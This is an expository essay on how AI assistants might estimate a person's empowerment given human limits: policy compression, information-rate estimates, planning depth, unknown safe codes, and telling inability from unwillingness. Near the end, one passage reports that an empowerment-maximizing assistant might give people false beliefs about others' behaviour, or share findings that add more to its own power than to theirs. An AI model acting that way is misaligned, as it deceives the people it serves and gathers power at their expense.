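In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the habit-based version of the model with 200 people online. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of a few images, and normally had two seconds to respond. Lai and Gershman varied how often images appeared and how many keys were correct for each, while keeping the average and maximum rewards equal between the conditions they compared. They call $I(S;A)$ "policy complexity" and lowering it "policy compression".

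People were biased toward the keys they pressed most often overall. This bias was stronger when the same key was correct for several images, when people had more to remember, and when time was short. Models without a penalty for complexity, including one with a separate working memory, could not reproduce these results.

A small example shows why this matters for an assistant. Suppose key A is right for two images, key B is right for a third and key C is never right. Take $e^\beta = 7$ again, and let the person's default be to press each key as often as it is right, so A two times in three and B one time in three. On the third image, the habit-based rule predicts that she presses B 78% of the time and A 22%. The ordinary Boltzmann rule also predicts 78% for B, but it splits the errors evenly between A and C. On the first two images, the habit-based rule predicts the right key 93% of the time,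 and the ordinary rule still predicts 78%. An assistant that used the ordinary rule would therefore underrate this person in familiar situations, and it would miss that her mistakes in unfamiliar ones are nearly always familiar actions. It would do better to ask for confirmation only when someone takes their usual action in unusual circumstances.

The experiment used three keys and a few pictures, and it tested habits formed within a session. Habits formed over many years might have a stronger effect. The formula can also overstate the effect of habit. If an action has a default probability of zero, it stays at zero however much the person wants its result, so a model that took its default from a short record of behavior would rule out everything the person hadn't yet tried.

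### How many bits per second

If a person processes information at a steady rate, the amount they can process for a choice is that rate multiplied by the time available. Hick found evidence for a steady rate in 1952. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that reaction times in his task grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each additional bit added the same amount of time. An assistant could then make a longer menu usable by giving the person more time.

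Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of such measurements and put the overall rate at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist copying English text at 120 words a minute makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

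A standard empowerment calculation would treat all 26 letters as equally available at every keystroke, which gives 47 bits per second. Nobody can reach that rate, because typists slow down sharply when the characters are random.

Finger movement does not seem to be the main limit on how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits per second, even though the competitor did not have to carry out the solution at the same time.

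Most of these figures describe exceptional people. According to The New York Times (2024), the typing study behind the 120-word figure found an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, which is about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic. The estimates also vary by task. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits and for choosing quickly between responses, but 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated from people's accuracy that the capacity to select and prioritize information is 3 to 4 bits per second.

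Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes the 10-bit figure as the speed at which people update high-level choices. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes many fine movements and corrections, but this measure counts only the choice to make the turn.

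An assistant therefore has to match the limit to its own definition of the state. The 10-bit limit applies if two states differ in which room a person goes to, but not if they differ only in exactly where the person's foot lands, because reflexes and practiced movement may handle that.

A limit of 10 bits per second rarely affects a choice from a menu. A person with ten seconds to choose a dish could process 100 bits, and picking one of 64 dishes takes only 6. The limit therefore doesn't explain why Rosa orders the wrong lunch, and an assistant that modeled no other limit would treat her as almost perfectly rational. The limit starts to matter when steps are short. In the maze with five possible moves, an agent that moves ten times a second could send 23 bits per second, more than twice the rate at which a person could deliberately choose.

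The device can impose a much lower limit than the mind does. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains until forming and confirming intentions becomes the bottleneck. The rates measured so far come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so Jiang leaves open how fast any hidden stream of intentions might be.

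### Putting a limit into the empowerment estimate

A limit on processing can enter the person link directly. Suppose Rosa sees the state $S$, chooses an action $A$ in light of her wish $W$, and the next state depends only on $S$ and $A$. If her wish is independent of $S$, then

$$I(W;S') \le I(W;S,A) = I(W;A \mid S) \le I(W,S;A).$$

The right-hand side includes all the information her action reflects about both what she wants and what she sees. If she can process 0.6 bits per decision, each decision can convey at most 0.6 bits of her intention to the world, however the world is redesigned. For the hall lamp with the faulty timer, the bound is 1 bit, and she needs the full bit.

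Published estimates have limited the actor by shortening the list of action sequences. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2011), in *Impoverished empowerment*, considered it implausible that an animal could survey every sequence, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Their method groups sequences with similar outcomes and keeps one from each group, up to a limit. In one grid world, an agent with four moves had 64 three-step sequences but could end up in only 16 places. Keeping 16 sequences, one for each place, preserved its full empowerment of 4 bits. When it could keep only 12, it dropped routes to places that many sequences could reach.

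The method also makes long horizons practical to compute. To build 15-step sequences, Anthony and colleagues examine every five-step sequence, keep 16, extend each by five steps, and repeat. They examine 33,792 sequences this way instead of about a billion.

As a model of a person, the method keeps the wrong action sequences. When it could keep only four of 4,096 six-step sequences, the ones it kept in typical runs led to places that no other sequence reached. Lai and Gershman's participants instead simplified toward the actions they used most. A newcomer who knows four routes through a town probably knows the ones to work and the shops, not the four with the most unusual destinations. A tight limit also makes the score of little use for comparing situations. With a limit of four, any place with at least four distinguishable outcomes scores 2 bits. In this study, Anthony and colleagues gave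 up scoring states and used the method to pick out useful behavior.

More recent work charges for actions. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines feasible empowerment as the channel capacity over sequences whose total cost fits the starting budget:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c(a_t) \le r(s_0).$$

If a person can either rest, which uses no resources, or walk, which uses one unit, at each of three steps, there are eight possible sequences. With only one unit available, four of them are feasible, so feasible empowerment is at most 2 bits. In a small simulated world, raising a skill parameter increased the median score from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. Tsiokos notes that checking resources only at the start can make the estimate too high or too low when they run down or recover differently along different paths. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) examines how much empowerment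 an agent gets per joule of energy used.

A budget of this kind suits fatigue, money or battery charge, which make some sequences of actions impossible. It suits limited attention poorly, for the same reason that a shorter list of actions doesn't capture Rosa's tremor. She can press any of 64 buttons but can't reliably press the right one.

### What $\beta$ leaves out

The Boltzmann rule remains the usual way for an assistant to model a person's limited rationality, partly because it needs only one number, $\beta$. But $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, since only the product $\beta U$ affects the choice. If someone with $e^\beta = 7$ faces two options worth 0 and 1, she picks the better one 88% of the time. Rescaling the values to 0 and 10 without changing $\beta$ makes the rule predict one mistake in about 280 million choices. An assistant that estimated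 $\beta$ from her lunch orders can't apply it to train tickets unless it also knows how much more the tickets matter to her. Heitzig and Potham avoid part of the problem by scoring every goal between 0 and 1, but a single $\beta$ then assumes that people take equal care over trivial and vital goals. If the model instead limits her to a fixed budget in bits and there is one right answer, raising the stakes doesn't change how often it predicts she will choose correctly.

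$\beta$ also varies with what the person is doing. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studied programs that learn people's preferences from several kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons between two options. Earlier work had typically used one constant $\beta$ for every kind. In simulations and a user study, fitting $\beta$ separately to data for each kind worked better, and overestimating it could make what the program learned much less accurate. When people acted very suboptimally, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations even at the same $\beta$. In 2026, Farhadi and colleagues still used a single $\beta$, while Heitzig and Potham let it vary.

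Systematic error is harder to fix. With a uniform default and any positive $\beta$, the best option is always the most likely choice. Someone who has confused the names of two towns will choose the wrong one most of the time. Only a negative $\beta$ could reproduce that pattern, and it describes a person who prefers bad outcomes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that a fitted $\beta$ helped even when people had strong systematic biases, which is good evidence for using one to infer what someone wants. But an assistant deciding what to offer also needs to know which options the person will get wrong, and a single $\beta$ applied to every option doesn't provide that information.

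The ordinary rule also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose Rosa likes soup and salad equally and picks each half the time. If the menu then lists the same soup a second time under another name, the rule predicts that salad will drop to a third of her orders. Ortega and Braun note that their version can avoid such results, because a new set of options may change the default or $\beta$ itself. But until someone works out how they change, the formula can't predict what a person will choose from a menu they haven't seen.

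## How far ahead people plan, and options they do not know about

Most of what people want takes a series of choices, unlike a menu, where every option is one choice away. To estimate how much control a person has over such outcomes, an assistant has to decide how far ahead to look, estimate how far ahead the person looks, and decide whether to count options the person has never discovered.

### Three different horizons

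Rosa is willing to spend a year learning Italian, but she plans her studying only a week ahead. If her assistant estimates her empowerment over the next hour, learning Italian adds nothing to the estimate. The year reflects her patience, the week is her planning depth, and the hour is the estimator's horizon. A mistake about any of these can distort the estimate.

Heitzig and Potham discount a person's goals by $\gamma_h$ and use a second discount, $\gamma_r$, to set how much the assistant cares about power the person will have later. Planning depth belongs in the goal-conditioned policy, not in either discount, because it changes which actions the person takes.

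If a person is certain to reach a goal in $d$ steps, the goal's attainment capability is $\gamma_h^d$, where $\gamma_h$ is the discount factor. For a goal 20 steps away, this is $0.9^{20} = 0.12$ when $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and $0.99^{20} = 0.82$ when $\gamma_h = 0.99$. Goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$ squares these figures to 0.015 and 0.67, which raises the ratio between them from about 7 to about 45.

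Say the assistant can take Rosa to a corner shop, where she could reach any of three goals in two steps, or to the city center, where she could reach any of 20 goals in 20 steps.

| Discount per step | Corner shop | City center |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 bits | −1.76 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.53 bits | 3.74 bits |

The better destination changes at a discount factor of about 0.95. Interpreting that number also requires knowing how long a step is. At 0.99, a goal loses half its value after 69 steps, which is just over a minute if a step lasts a second and about ten weeks if it lasts a day. Heitzig and Potham list the discount factor $\gamma_h$ among the normative parameters, which are chosen rather than measured, although how long Rosa will wait for something is an empirical fact about her.

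A fixed horizon of $n$ steps can be too short or too long. If it is too short, the assistant may block a route because its benefits lie just beyond the cut-off, as happened with the maze tunnel in the experiment Cannell described. If it is too long, different situations get the same score. Suppose Rosa can get to 30 places in her flat, and can reach any of them from any other within 40 steps. With a horizon of 40 steps or more, every place scores $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, so the assistant has no reason to move her walking stick closer to the bed. Only changes she can't reverse would still affect the score.

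### The narrow bridge

An estimator with the right horizon can still miss options within it. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, in a Minecraft-like block world. A narrow bridge led to a much larger area. The agent could choose from 12 actions at each step, and only one sequence of four actions would take it across. A ten-step horizon was long enough to include the crossing and some of the area beyond.

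Exhaustive search would find the bridge, but it would have to try $12^{10}$ sequences, or about 62 billion. The usual shortcut is to sample random sequences and count the different places where they end. A random sequence has a 1 in $12^4 = 20{,}736$ chance of starting with the right four actions. A limit of 10,000 simulated actions leaves room for roughly 900 sequences, so the chance that at least one begins that way is only about 4%. In 100 runs, the agent headed for the bridge 2% of the time with random sampling and 52% of the time with Salge and colleagues' best method. That method uses more of its simulated actions on openings that have already led to new places, counts the places visited along the way, and tries every possible action at the last step.

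When an agent scores its own future, missing the bridge is an error in the computation, but when an assistant scores a person's future, the choice of method is also an assumption about what she can do. Using exhaustive search means assuming she can find any sequence of actions that exists, while using random sampling, as Du and colleagues did for their copilot, means assuming she can reach only what she would reach by acting at random. Someone who can see the bridge would walk across it, so random sampling underestimates her options, and an assistant that relied on it might block the bridge with a trolley.

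A locked door with a 12-key keypad and a four-key code has the same structure of actions and results as the bridge, since only one of 20,736 possible four-action sequences leads to the large area. But here exhaustive search overrates anyone who doesn't have the code, and random sampling is about right. More computing power would therefore make the assistant's estimate better for the bridge and worse for the keypad. The two cases differ only in what the person knows, which the assistant can't learn from the structure of the world.

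### How many moves people look ahead

Limited foresight can remove most of a person's control even when nothing is hidden by a code. Suppose a clinic has 16 rooms, each at the end of its own series of four left or right turns, and the corridors are one-way. Rosa can tell which rooms lie within the next two turns. She has to guess the first two turns, so she finds the right room a quarter of the time, and her power is

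$$\log_2\big(16 \times 0.25^2\big) = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

If she could plan all four turns, it would be 4 bits, and each extra turn of foresight adds 2 bits. Standard empowerment is 4 bits however far ahead she can plan.

Signs at each turn would also give Rosa the full 4 bits without any planning. A long horizon in the estimator is therefore harmless if each step toward a goal is easy to recognize, but misleading otherwise. An assistant that overrates Rosa's foresight has no reason to put up the signs. One that underrates it might send her to a four-room clinic, where she has 2 bits, even though she knows the larger building well enough to have 4 bits there.

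In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used moves from a larger relative of tic-tac-toe to estimate how far ahead people plan. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. In the study's model, a player judges positions by patterns of pieces, overlooking some patterns at random, then extends the most promising line of play and drops branches that look bad. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each player's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line the model found.

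Planning depth was estimated at four to six moves, counting the opponent's replies, so six moves ahead includes only three of the player's own. Depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session among 30 people who played five sessions, and it also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Another 30 people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but didn't play better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns.

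The trends in estimated planning depth are more convincing than the estimates themselves. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest that people look less far ahead than the model estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that only the first few moves in the model's plan are definite, and that the model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When they let it stop sooner, the estimates were lower but still increased with expertise.

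People who are new to a game seem to plan much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 other board games, almost all of them unfamiliar. Each person played one round of each game they tried. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than a model that looks about five moves ahead, and it was the best explanation in 37 of the 41 games. The deeper model also evaluated positions more like an expert, so depth may not account for the whole difference. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper versions predicted moves about as well.

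An assistant that redesigns something a person uses may reduce how far ahead she can plan. Someone who thinks five steps ahead in software she has used for years may plan only one step ahead after an update, even if the new version gives her more options.

How far ahead people plan also depends on the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. In each, they had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan for as many as eight gems. Eluchans and colleagues compared each path, up to the first time the player backtracked, with the paths of programs that planned one to eight gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, the program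 that most often matched best was the one that planned only as far ahead as the puzzle required.

An assistant that assumed a fixed planning depth of three would underestimate these players on the hard puzzles. The players may have been unusually willing to think, since the analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles. Their play looked more random on puzzles that demanded more planning, so deeper plans are probably less reliable. When they had a choice of routes, they favored well-connected points over the shortest path. Eluchans and colleagues compare this preference to empowerment because it keeps options open.

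These studies measure planning depth in different units. One counts gems, which can each be several grid steps away, while another counts board game moves, which each involve a single piece. An assistant therefore can't take a depth of five from one task and use it in another.

### Stopping at an unpleasant step

People also plan less far ahead when something bad is in the way. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost money. The volunteers then chose sequences of two to eight moves, trying to get the highest total. Certain moves lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, but the next move could win 140 pence.

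In the group that faced losses of 140 pence, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so ignoring everything beyond that loss cost people nothing. In the other two groups, people still ignored what lay beyond the large loss, even though doing so cost them money. They could overcome this habit in short sequences. When the loss was worth taking, they took it in a three-move sequence, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

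Huys and colleagues compared several explanations. A model that searches every sequence to the end matched 77% of choices, and the best model matched 91%. In the best model, the search may stop after any step, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and boxes that have given good rewards in the past are extra attractive. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 participants. The participants also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this didn't explain the higher probability of stopping.

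Stopping a search early has the same mathematical effect as impatience. If a person's search stops 10% of the time after each step, a reward beyond three steps gets an average weight of $0.9^3 = 0.73$, as if she discounted it at 0.9 per step. If one of those steps is a large loss, after which she stops half the time, the weight drops to $0.9^2 \times 0.5 = 0.41$.

An assistant that inferred a discount factor $\gamma_h$ of 0.9 from a person's choices wouldn't know whether she cares less about distant goals or hasn't thought about them. It could help an impatient person by bringing goals closer, and someone who hasn't looked far enough ahead by showing her that completing a tedious form would get her a refund. If the assistant uses $\gamma_h$ to account for her failure to look ahead, it will conclude that she has little use for the refund.

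### A safe with a million codes

Planning depth concerns how people combine actions whose results they know. If a person doesn't know the results, she may be unable to use even an option one step away. Suppose Rosa inherits a safe with a six-digit code she doesn't know. Only one of the million possible codes opens it, and she has one try.

Its capacity is 1 bit, because one code always opens the safe and any other always leaves it closed. That figure is the same for Rosa as it was for her aunt, who knew the code by heart. To find how much control Rosa has, start from her wish, $W$, and suppose she is equally likely to want the safe open or closed. She can always leave it closed. If she wants it open, she types a code at random and succeeds with probability $p = 10^{-6}$. The information that her wish carries into the outcome is

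$$I(W;S') = h\!\left(\tfrac{p}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(p) \approx \tfrac{p}{2},$$

or half a millionth of a bit.

| Measure | Rosa doesn't know the code | Rosa knows the code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information if every code is equally likely | 0.00002 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| Information from her wish to the safe | 0.0000005 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | Almost 0 bits | 1 bit |

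Telling her the code doesn't increase capacity, but it adds almost a full bit to the control she can use. An assistant that maximized standard empowerment would therefore have no reason to mention it. An estimate based on random actions is nearly right for Rosa but badly wrong for her aunt.

Knowing only part of the code gives Rosa little control. If she learns five of the six digits, she gets in one time in ten, and her control is 0.05 bits. The last digit adds the other 0.95 bits. An assistant that judged each hint by its immediate effect would find almost no benefit in giving the first one, so it needs a longer planning horizon to start teaching.

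If Rosa can keep trying codes, her patience matters. Trying all million codes at five seconds each takes 58 days. The average discounted value of finding the right one is about 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.99 per try, and 0.63 with a discount factor of 0.999999. An estimator with a 60-day horizon that ignores patience would treat the safe as certain to open, even for someone who would give up after ten minutes.

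### Doing something by luck and doing it at will

Philosophers use the same case to work out what "can" means. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Nothing stops her from dialing any number, including the right one. Schwarz distinguishes two senses of "can". Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she could choose to do something that would in fact open it, but not "transparently", which requires, roughly, that she could open it just by deciding to.

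Schwarz uses obligation to argue for taking the stricter sense seriously. Even if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, it seems wrong to say that Maisy ought to open it, and nobody would blame her for failing. Schwarz rejects the reply that she has the obligation and is merely blameless, because claims about what people ought to do are supposed to guide them, and "open the safe" gives Maisy nothing to act on. An assistant's list of a person's options has a similar purpose, so a list of what someone can choose today shouldn't include an option they couldn't act on if they wanted to.

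The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related distinction, due to the philosopher Alfred Mele, between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, but she had no control over it. Channel capacity handles the die correctly because it subtracts the randomness in which number a throw produces. It doesn't subtract the luck in opening the safe, because each code has a definite result and the luck lies in which code she picks.

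Capacity also counts people as able to do things they can't do even in Schwarz's weaker sense. In another of his examples, Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favorite piece. Charley can effectively play Eddie's favorite piece, and a single sentence from an assistant would let him do it at will. Someone who has never touched a piano can't play it in either sense. A calculation that treats every sequence of key presses as an available action counts both people as equally able to play it.

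One traditional theory holds that a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. Heitzig and Potham's attainment capability is a probability of success, so it is close to a graded version of this theory. By this test, Maisy can't open the safe, because she would almost certainly fail if she tried.

People can also lack an ability for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do it now. She lacks an opportunity, the beginner at the piano lacks skill, and Maisy, as Schwarz says, lacks only information. An assistant should bring the tennis player a racket, teach the beginner to play and tell Maisy the code. It could also simplify Maisy's task by fitting the safe with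 a fingerprint reader, so she doesn't need the code. An assistant that records only that a person can't do something has no basis for choosing among these kinds of help.

### Whether undiscovered options count

Political philosophers who measure freedom face a question similar to whether Rosa is better off for owning a safe she can't open. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer tie a person's freedom to the range of actions open to her, whether or not she wants to take them. On an account like this, opening the safe is one of Rosa's options even though she doesn't know the code, unless ignorance counts as an obstacle. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which Heitzig and Potham name as an inspiration, is concerned with what people are really able to do and be, so it is harder to count the contents of the safe in Rosa's favor.

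An assistant can use one of three rules to decide what counts as something a person can do. It can count anything that some sequence of her actions would achieve, only what she can do at will now, or whatever she could find or learn in the time she would be willing to spend. Three cases show how the rules differ. The code to one safe is on a slip of paper in a drawer. A piano piece would take Rosa a year to learn. Another safe has a 60-digit code that nobody kept, and neither she nor the assistant could find it in the lifetime of the universe.

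| What the assistant counts | Code in the drawer | Piano piece | Lost 60-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything possible | Says nothing, since the option already counts in full | Doesn't teach, for the same reason | Protects the safe as a real option |
| What she can do at will now | Reveals the code, but loses nothing by discarding the safe first | Has no reason to keep the piano, and might swap it for something simpler | Ignores it |
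| What she could find or learn | Reveals the code and keeps the safe | Teaches her and keeps the piano | Ignores it |

Counting everything possible gives absurd results when the code is lost. An assistant that followed this rule would trade away Rosa's only lamp switch, worth 1 bit, for two safes that nobody will ever open, worth 2 bits.

Counting only what Rosa can do at will measures her control today much better, but it doesn't protect anything she hasn't discovered yet. The assistant might clear out the drawer the day before she would have found the slip. It might also be wrong about what she knows, and once it has thrown something away, it can't correct the mistake. Looking further ahead helps, because an assistant that cares about Rosa's control a year from now has a reason to keep the piano and teach her to play it. With a long enough horizon, this rule begins to act like the third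 one.

Counting what Rosa could find or learn handles all three cases best, but it is the hardest rule to apply. The assistant has to predict what she would discover and how long she would persist, and those predictions are harder to check than whether she knows a code.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can follow this rule if the person's predicted policy includes finding things out. A goal that she has no chance of reaching adds nothing to her power, so the lost code adds nothing. But the measure gives little weight to things she only might discover. If Rosa has a 20% chance of coming across the slip in time, and the assistant ignores delay, her power over the safe is $\log_2(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.06$ bits with $\zeta = 2$ and 0.23 bits with $\zeta = 1.1$. Raising $\zeta$ to make an assistant prefer reliable options therefore also makes it less careful to preserve options she has not yet discovered.

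Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that maximizes their measure to give people useful information and teach them skills, though they present this as an intuition without proving it. In other cases they describe, the assistant might instead give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate and reach more of their goals. It might also share research findings that only an AI could understand, which would add more to its own power than to theirs. If the safe held something Rosa could hurt herself with, the assistant would weigh the control she gains now against what she might lose later, and reveal the code only if it thought harm very unlikely.

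Even harmless information takes attention. By the menu rule, someone with $\beta = 3$ who already has 19 equally distracting options gains nothing when the assistant tells her about a twentieth. The assistant would do better to mention the new option when she needs it, or to replace an option she never uses, if it knows why she never uses it.

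## Telling inability from unwillingness

Stairs are the only way up to the roof terrace in Rosa's building. In 20 days the assistant has never seen her use them, but it would see the same thing whether she can't climb stairs or can climb them and has no interest in the terrace. If she can't climb them, a stairlift would give her somewhere new to go. If she can but isn't interested, a stairlift would add nothing, and locking the stairwell would take away something she could use.

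### Twenty days without the stairs

Suppose that 20% of people like Rosa can't use the stairs, and that the others go up on 10% of days. Someone who can climb then stays off the stairs for 20 days with a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, while someone who can't climb is certain to. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Rosa can't use them is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^{20}} = 67\%.$$

After 60 days without a visit, the probability of inability is over 99%. But this result depends heavily on how often able people want to go up, assumed here to be 10% of days. If they go up on only 2% of days, 20 days without a visit raise the probability of inability from 20% to only 27%.

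Now suppose that half of the people who can climb never want to visit the terrace. They make up 40% of everyone, and they behave exactly like the 20% who can't climb. After $t$ days without a visit, the probability that Rosa can't use the stairs is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9^{t}}.$$

This is 31% after 20 days and never rises above a third. Watching for longer rules out people who go up now and then, but it can't separate the other two groups, so their ratio stays the same as in the assistant's prior.

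Observation is better at separating inability from unwillingness when motivation varies and ability doesn't. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses stories about tug-of-war tournaments in which an athlete's strength is constant but their effort changes from match to match. One weak pull could come from a weak athlete or a lazy one. An athlete who pulls weakly in every match is probably weak, but this inference holds only because the story specifies that people usually try fairly hard.

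### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Programs that infer what people want from what they do face a more general form of this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair of a reward function $R$, which gives the value to her of each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. They show that even if an observer knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, $R$ could still be any reward function, because a planner could produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

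Mindermann and Armstrong show that choosing the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate, doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ automatically. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes. In a third, doing what $\pi$ prescribes is the one thing she hates, and she always picks the worst action available. A short program can build any of these pairs from $\pi$. The true pair can't be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward function also produces $\pi$.

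Reversing both the sign of the reward and the way the planner responds to it also gives a planner-reward pair that produces the same behavior and is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a woman who avoids the stairs because she dislikes them from one who loves them and always acts against her own wishes.

These results hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

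### How far the result applies to capability

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows which actions are possible and what they do, so their theorem doesn't directly concern whether Rosa can climb stairs. But a similar argument does. Take any list of abilities that includes everything she has done, and suppose she values those actions at 1 and all others at 0. A rational person with those abilities and values would behave just as Rosa does. Her behavior therefore puts a lower limit on what she can do but no upper limit. (Even the lower limit needs care, because someone who once opened a safe by luck can't do it at will.)

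A preference for simplicity again favors the extremes. "She can do everything" and "she can do only what she has done" are both short descriptions, but the first leads to overrating her abilities and the second to underrating them. It takes longer to describe someone who can manage one flight of stairs in the morning, with a handrail, if her hip isn't hurting.

Capability is easier to establish than reward. A single climb proves that Rosa could make it that day, while no single action rules out any reward function. We can also judge her ability from physical evidence that doesn't depend on what she wants, such as the strength of her legs.

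Estimators that never infer a reward avoid part of the problem. Standard empowerment needs only a list of actions and their effects. Effective empowerment needs the person's policy, which is the one thing Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer has. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a practical reason for using effective empowerment, which is that an assistant has data on how people behave now but not on the more powerful policies they might follow. With either estimator, though, someone still has to decide whether climbing the stairs belongs on Rosa's list of actions, or whether it matters that she never climbs them.

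Goal-attainment power avoids less of the problem. It doesn't use Rosa's actual goal, but it requires a goal-conditioned policy, which is a planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. By their theorem, the planner is as uncertain as the reward. Suppose she always takes the lift to floor 6. That fits a planner that would take her to whichever of the eight floors she wanted, which gives her 3 bits of power over the lift. It also fits a planner that would press 6 whatever she wanted, which gives her none.

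The table shows what each estimate implies for the terrace, assuming Rosa has steady hands, can reach all eight floors by lift, and in practice goes to floor 6 nine times in ten and floor 2 otherwise.

| Estimate | Stairs as they are | Stairs locked | With a stairlift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard empowerment, with climbing on the list | 3.17 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits, unless she starts using it |
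| Goal-attainment power, assuming she can climb | 3.17 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, assuming she can't | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits |

Standard empowerment counts the unused stairs in full, so it gives a reason to protect them but no reason to install a stairlift. Effective empowerment ignores the stairs, so it gives no reason to do either. Goal-attainment power can recommend the right action in both cases, but only if the assistant correctly guesses how she would behave if she wanted to visit the terrace.

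### Working out ability from known preferences

People routinely make this kind of guess about each other. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, suggest that even young children do it by weighing rewards against costs:

$$U(a,s) = R(s) - C(a).$$

The cost $C$ depends partly on the person, since the same obstacle is harder for some people than for others.

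In one experiment, children aged five and six watched two puppets choose between a cookie and a cracker. When both treats were on a short box, both puppets took the cookie. When the cookie was on a tall box, both took the cracker from the short one. The children knew that only one puppet could climb the tall box, that Cookie Monster preferred cookies, and that Grover liked both treats equally. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but only Cookie Monster had a reason to, and 12 of the 16 children correctly picked him as the one who couldn't. In a version with other treats, where Grover was the one with a preference, 13 of 16 picked Grover.

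A preferred treat on the tall box is worth the climb if

$$R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{other}} > C_{\text{tall}} - C_{\text{short}},$$

so a puppet's choice reveals something about how hard it finds climbing. If the preferred treat is on the short box, the puppet should take it whatever its ability, and the choice reveals nothing. When Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked other children to place the treats so as to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favorite on the tall box.

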